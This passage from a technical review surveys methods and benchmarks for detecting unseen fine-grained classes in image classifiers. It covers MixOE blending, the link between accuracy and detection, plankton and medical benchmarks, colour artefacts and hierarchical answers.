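Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain on supplied outliers, showed the same pattern. It caught nearly all the far unknowns in three of the four tasks but did slightly worse than softmax on near ones in all four. Zhang and colleagues had removed 491,000 pictures related to birds, butterflies, cars and aircraft from the training outliers, so known classes among the outliers are unlikely to explain the weaker results on near unknowns. Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure made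 their bird, car and aircraft classifiers worse at detection, but they could not rule out known classes among the outliers as the cause.

To look for the cause, Zhang and colleagues projected the features onto a plane. The far unknowns lay in a compact region surrounded by the training outliers. The near unknowns were more spread out, and many lay beside or inside the clusters of known images, where there were no training outliers. This is only suggestive, because reducing 2,048 features to two can make separate groups appear to overlap.

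### Blending known images with outliers

Their remedy, MixOE, creates training images between the two groups. It combines a known image $x_{\text{in}}$ with an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$, using a random share $m$ between 0 and 1. The linear version averages the pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{out}}$$

The other version, called "cut", pastes part of one image into the other. In both, the target probabilities are a matching blend of the known image's label $y_{\text{in}}$ and equal probabilities for all $K$ known classes:

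$$\tilde{y} = m\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Suppose there are three known gull species, and a blended image is 60% gull and 40% bookshelf. The target probability is 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 73%, for the correct species and 13% for each of the others. The target for the correct species is 100% if the image is all gull, and every species gets 33% if it is all bookshelf, so the classifier learns to become less confident gradually as the gull's share of the image falls. The training loss is the ordinary loss on known images plus a weighted classification loss on blended images.

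The table gives the percentage of unknown images that the softmax score detected after each kind of training, averaged over the three splits. Each cell gives the near result, then the far result.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | MixOE (cut) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 22 / 69 | 21 / 98 | 27 / 92 |
| Butterflies | 33 / 88 | 31 / 93 | 40 / 94 |
| Cars | 56 / 87 | 52 / 100 | 69 / 100 |
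| Aircraft | 21 / 71 | 20 / 99 | 29 / 99 |

MixOE improved near detection on every dataset, by 4 to 13 points, and raised classification accuracy by an average of 1.1 points. AUROC for near detection rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points. With MixOE, the bird classifier still missed almost three quarters of the unseen birds.

About half of the near gain doesn't require outliers. When Zhang and colleagues blended known images only with each other, the cut version caught 2 to 9 points more near unknowns than ordinary training did, but 3 to 12 points fewer far ones. Blending with outliers therefore adds to the near gain and avoids the loss on far inputs. The method may work mainly by making the classifier less confident when part of the evidence is missing, since a gull with a piece of bookshelf pasted over it doesn't look much like an unseen gull.

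These results are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison predates the relative Mahalanobis distance and the use of generated sibling names with vision-language models. The ImageNet pretraining data also included many images of birds and vehicles, so the networks had probably learned something about the withheld classes.

### TernaryMixOE

In *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023) extended the method by also blending pairs of known images, with their labels blended to match. They reasoned that an unseen aircraft often looks like something between two known ones.

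They also graded the unknown aircraft by the level of classification they withheld: a whole manufacturer (such as de Havilland), a family (such as the Airbus A340), or a single variant (such as the Boeing 737-400). The table gives the AUROC of the softmax score, in percent.

| Training | Unseen manufacturer | Unseen family | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 88.4 | 75.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 88.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 |
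| MixOE | 94.9 | 90.5 | 79.3 |
| TernaryMixOE | 93.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 |

Detection got harder at each finer level, and performance dropped most at the finest. TernaryMixOE beat MixOE on unseen variants, accepting 49.9% of unknowns at the usual threshold compared with MixOE's 59.4%. MixOE was better on the other two levels.

Blending helped with aircraft, but on satellite images of ships it did worse than plain outlier exposure. With known types of military ship as ID, plain outlier exposure had an AUROC of 97.0% on civilian ships and 85.5% on other military ships, compared with 95.5% and 83.0% for TernaryMixOE and 94.0% and 79.5% for MixOE. Fleischmann and colleagues suggest that blending is less effective here because the ships' resolution varies widely or because satellite images differ from ordinary photographs.

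### Does a more accurate classifier detect more unknowns?

On aircraft images, both blending methods improved classification accuracy as well as near out-of-distribution detection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argue that the two generally improve together. Across different training losses and architectures, they found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at recognising unknown ones. They then improved the accuracy of an ordinary classifier and used its maximum logit as the detection score. This approach matched or beat more elaborate methods on several benchmarks.

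A plausible reason is that a fine-grained classifier becomes more accurate by representing more of the small differences between sibling classes, and an unseen sibling class is likely to differ in some of the same ways.

Vaze and colleagues also divided unseen classes into easy and hard ones, with the hard classes sharing more attributes, such as the shape of a bird's bill, with known classes. Wang and colleagues found that the hard classes of birds, cars and aircraft were harder to detect, with the maximum logit's AUROC 8 to 12 points lower than on the easy ones.

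Some later results fit the correlation between accuracy and detection. In the plankton study by Han and colleagues, 15 of the 20 detectors run on all nine networks detected unseen plankton best on a DenseNet, and the three DenseNets were also the most accurate networks. But the DenseNets share a design, and eight of the nine networks had accuracies between 94.9% and 96.2%, so the design may matter more than the accuracy.

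The correlation is weaker across networks that differ more. Among the more accurate networks that Li and colleagues compared, pretraining data mattered more than accuracy. ViT-B/16 and SwinV2-B were also each worse at detecting near inputs than a less accurate network when measured with at least one common detection score.

Changes in training can also affect classification accuracy and out-of-distribution detection differently. For ships, training with an energy-based form of outlier exposure raised accuracy from 93.8% to 94.2%, but detection with the energy score had an AUROC of 83.2%, compared with 87.8% for softmax after ordinary training. On aircraft, MixOE and TernaryMixOE differed in accuracy by no more than 0.01 points, but their ranking in detection varied with the level of the classification.

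The correlation therefore still tends to hold, mostly among similar networks. Improving a given classifier is a reasonable first step, but accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between architectures or pretrained models.

### Plankton

The plankton benchmark tests detectors on images from a monitoring programme in Daya Bay, near Shenzhen. Some of its known classes, such as jellyfish, can clog the cooling systems of nuclear power plants. Han and colleagues divided 92 categories into 54 known classes, 26 near-OOD classes of other organisms, and 12 far-OOD classes such as bubbles and body fragments. They added a second far-OOD group from seven general datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number images.

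The table gives each detector's AUROC in percent, using the network on which it performed best. That network can differ between the near and far results, and selecting the best one makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

| Detector | Unseen plankton (near) | Bubbles and particles (far) | General datasets (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Energy | 94.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
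| Nearest neighbour | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

Unseen plankton was the hardest group to detect with the Mahalanobis score and ViM, as expected, but the softmax score did better on it than on either far group. Sixteen of the 22 detectors had a higher AUROC on unseen plankton than on bubbles and particles.

The choice of networks may explain part of this reversal. Five detectors happened to use the same network for both results. Of these, the Mahalanobis score and the related Residual score did clearly worse on unseen plankton, while the other three did better by 1.5 points or less.

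The definition of "near" probably matters more. Han and colleagues put organisms in the near group if they were related to the known classes in form or ecology but were rarer or less important for monitoring. They did not select the closest relatives of known species. For example, the near group includes ostracods, tiny shelled crustaceans that may be easier for a classifier to separate from jellyfish than one gull species is from another. The 96.3% for ViM is therefore not comparable with results on unseen bird species.

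The benchmark also shows how much FPR95 depends on how the threshold is set. OpenMax adjusts class scores by the input's distance from class means. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it also accepted 89.0% of unseen plankton, which would make it almost useless for monitoring. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unseen plankton, it wrongly flagged only 17.3% of known images.

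### Medical images

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) contains three medical benchmarks. The classifiers learn to recognise cells in tumour tissue, instruments in gallbladder operations, and signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each benchmark, near unknowns come from a related medical setting and far ones from a clearly different setting.

| Known images | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
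| Cells from one tumour type | Cells from other tumour types | Cells from slides with another stain or sampling technique |
| Instruments in gallbladder operations | Other instruments in similar operations | Colon polyps, eye surgery |
| Brain scans, healthy or with Alzheimer's | Brains with strokes or tumours, CT scans of the head | Scans of the heart or abdomen |

The benchmark treats some altered images as still in-distribution, such as frames with surgical smoke or scans from a different machine, which agrees with the label rule. The tumour cells fit the rule less well, because a dividing cell from another type of tumour is still a dividing cell.

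The next table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over all detectors that use the same kind of information. The averages do not separate near from far unknowns.

| Information used | Tumour cells | Instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 66.1 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| Features and class scores | 57.2 | 50.7 | 69.9 |
| Class scores | 55.8 | 49.5 | 52.1 |

Detectors based on class scores performed close to chance in all three. For the brain scans, this is probably because the classifier has only two classes, so it needs to learn very few distinctions and can assign a scan with a tumour to either class with high confidence.

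Feature-based detectors worked much better there. On the two hardest near datasets, scans of brains with strokes and scans of brains with tumours, the four best detectors in *OpenMIBOOD* had AUROCs between 93.8% and almost 100%. Some of that success may come from the source of the images instead of the disease. The tumour scans came from another collection, whose creators had already processed them, so a detector could respond to traces of that processing.

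### Artefacts are not new classes

A medical image can also be unusual because of something in front of the patient. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies ink marks and colour charts in photographs of skin lesions. Under the label rule these photographs are in-distribution, because neither ink nor a colour chart changes whether a lesion is benign or malignant. The results therefore concern covariate shift and don't measure how well a detector finds a new disease.

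A study of 40 detectors found that most detected an artefact better when its colour resembled that of the region the classifier relies on, which in the skin images is the reddish-brown lesion. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. On the skin images, the average drop from similar to dissimilar colours was 7.1 points for detectors based on hidden features and 1.5 for those based mainly on the classifier's outputs. The effect is named after an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

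Two experiments support the idea that colour is the cause. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally, and detection again tended to be worse for colours unlike the lesion. They also trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the heart in all the training images, the score detected dark squares better.

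Their explanation is that changes in an artefact's colour mostly fall along directions in which the features of known images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight. They used the charts to identify five colour-sensitive directions, and removing these directions reduced the difference between ink colours for several detectors. Varying the colours of the training images was less reliable, and strong variation lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

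A red ink mark resembles one region of the image in colour, whereas a near-OOD bird resembles a whole class, so the effect need not contradict the rule that resemblance makes detection harder. The effect applies only to artefacts that are hard to detect. Anthony and colleagues excluded colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the image, because these were easy to detect whatever their colour.

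Two smaller tests treated ink on pills and metal nuts as an unseen type of defect, which is a new class in the study's terms. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell from 93.3% for similar colours to 86.2% for dissimilar ones on pills, and from 71.0% to 36.9% on nuts. These results suggest that an unseen class may be harder to detect if its distinguishing mark is unlike anything the classifier uses, but the tests had only 18 and 16 images with ink, too few to support a general rule.

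Flagging an artefact can still be useful, because the skin classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on photographs with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink.

### Answering "bird, species unknown"

In all these tests, the detector either accepts the classifier's answer or rejects the image. A third option is to give a less specific answer. In *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier that can answer "bird" when it can't identify the species.

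The classifier follows a tree of classes based on WordNet. At each branching point, it assigns probabilities to the branches below. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the class at its end:

$$p(\text{species}) = p(\text{bird}) \cdot p(\text{gull} \mid \text{bird}) \cdot p(\text{species} \mid \text{gull})$$

The classifier finds the most probable species, then gives the most specific answer on that species' taxonomic path whose probability exceeds a threshold. The table uses invented probabilities and a threshold of 80%.

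| Photograph | Bird | Gull | Best species | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known gull | 99% | 97% | 95% | The species |
| Unseen gull | 98% | 93% | 51% | "Gull" |
| Unseen heron | 96% | 40% | 25% | "Bird" |
| Truck | 30% | 20% | 15% | None |

Training also teaches the classifier to be uncertain at branching points that don't apply to an image. A photograph of a dog, for example, should get equal probabilities for all the branches under "bird". Images from other known classes serve as outliers, so the developer doesn't need to collect separate ones.

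On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Chen and colleagues counted an answer for an unknown image as correct if it named the closest category in the tree that contained the image's true class. At one threshold, 73% of the answers for unknown images were correct, but accuracy on known images fell from about 83% to 74%, partly because the classifier gave some of them a correct but less specific answer.

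The 73% is weak evidence of performance on sibling species, because 15 of the 17 withheld classes came from coarse branches of the tree. On the full ImageNet, the test used 229 withheld classes, 54 of them at the finest level. The next table gives AUROC in percent and includes ODIN, the rescaled softmax score of Liang and colleagues.

| Detector | Fine | Medium | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax | 74.3 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
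| Ordinary classifier, ODIN | 76.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Hierarchical classifier, path probability | 72.6 | 79.2 | 82.0 |

The hierarchical classifier did slightly worse than the softmax baseline on the finest unknowns. Near unknowns were harder to detect than far ones, by 6 points for softmax. This evidence is unusually clean because Chen and colleagues trained every network from scratch without the withheld classes, and all the images came from ImageNet, so neither earlier exposure to those classes nor a different source of images can explain the gap.

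A model can solve part of the problem by giving a less specific answer, because a gull of an unseen species is still in-distribution for the category "gull". That answer is correct and more useful than a bare rejection. It also makes some mistakes less serious. If the model wrongly treats a known species, such as the herring gull, as unseen and answers "gull", the user loses detail but isn't misled.

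The classifier must still decide whether to stop at "gull" or name a species, which is the original near-OOD problem. Its most common error on unknown images was to be too specific and name a known sibling of the unseen class. If the features don't record the leg colour that distinguishes an unseen gull from a known species, the probability of the known species can stay high at every level of the hierarchy.

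The answer "gull" also doesn't show why the classifier didn't name a species. The classifier can give that answer for a blurred photograph of a common species or a sharp photograph of a new one. A birdwatcher may be satisfied with "gull" in either case, but a biologist looking for new species would have to check both kinds of photograph.
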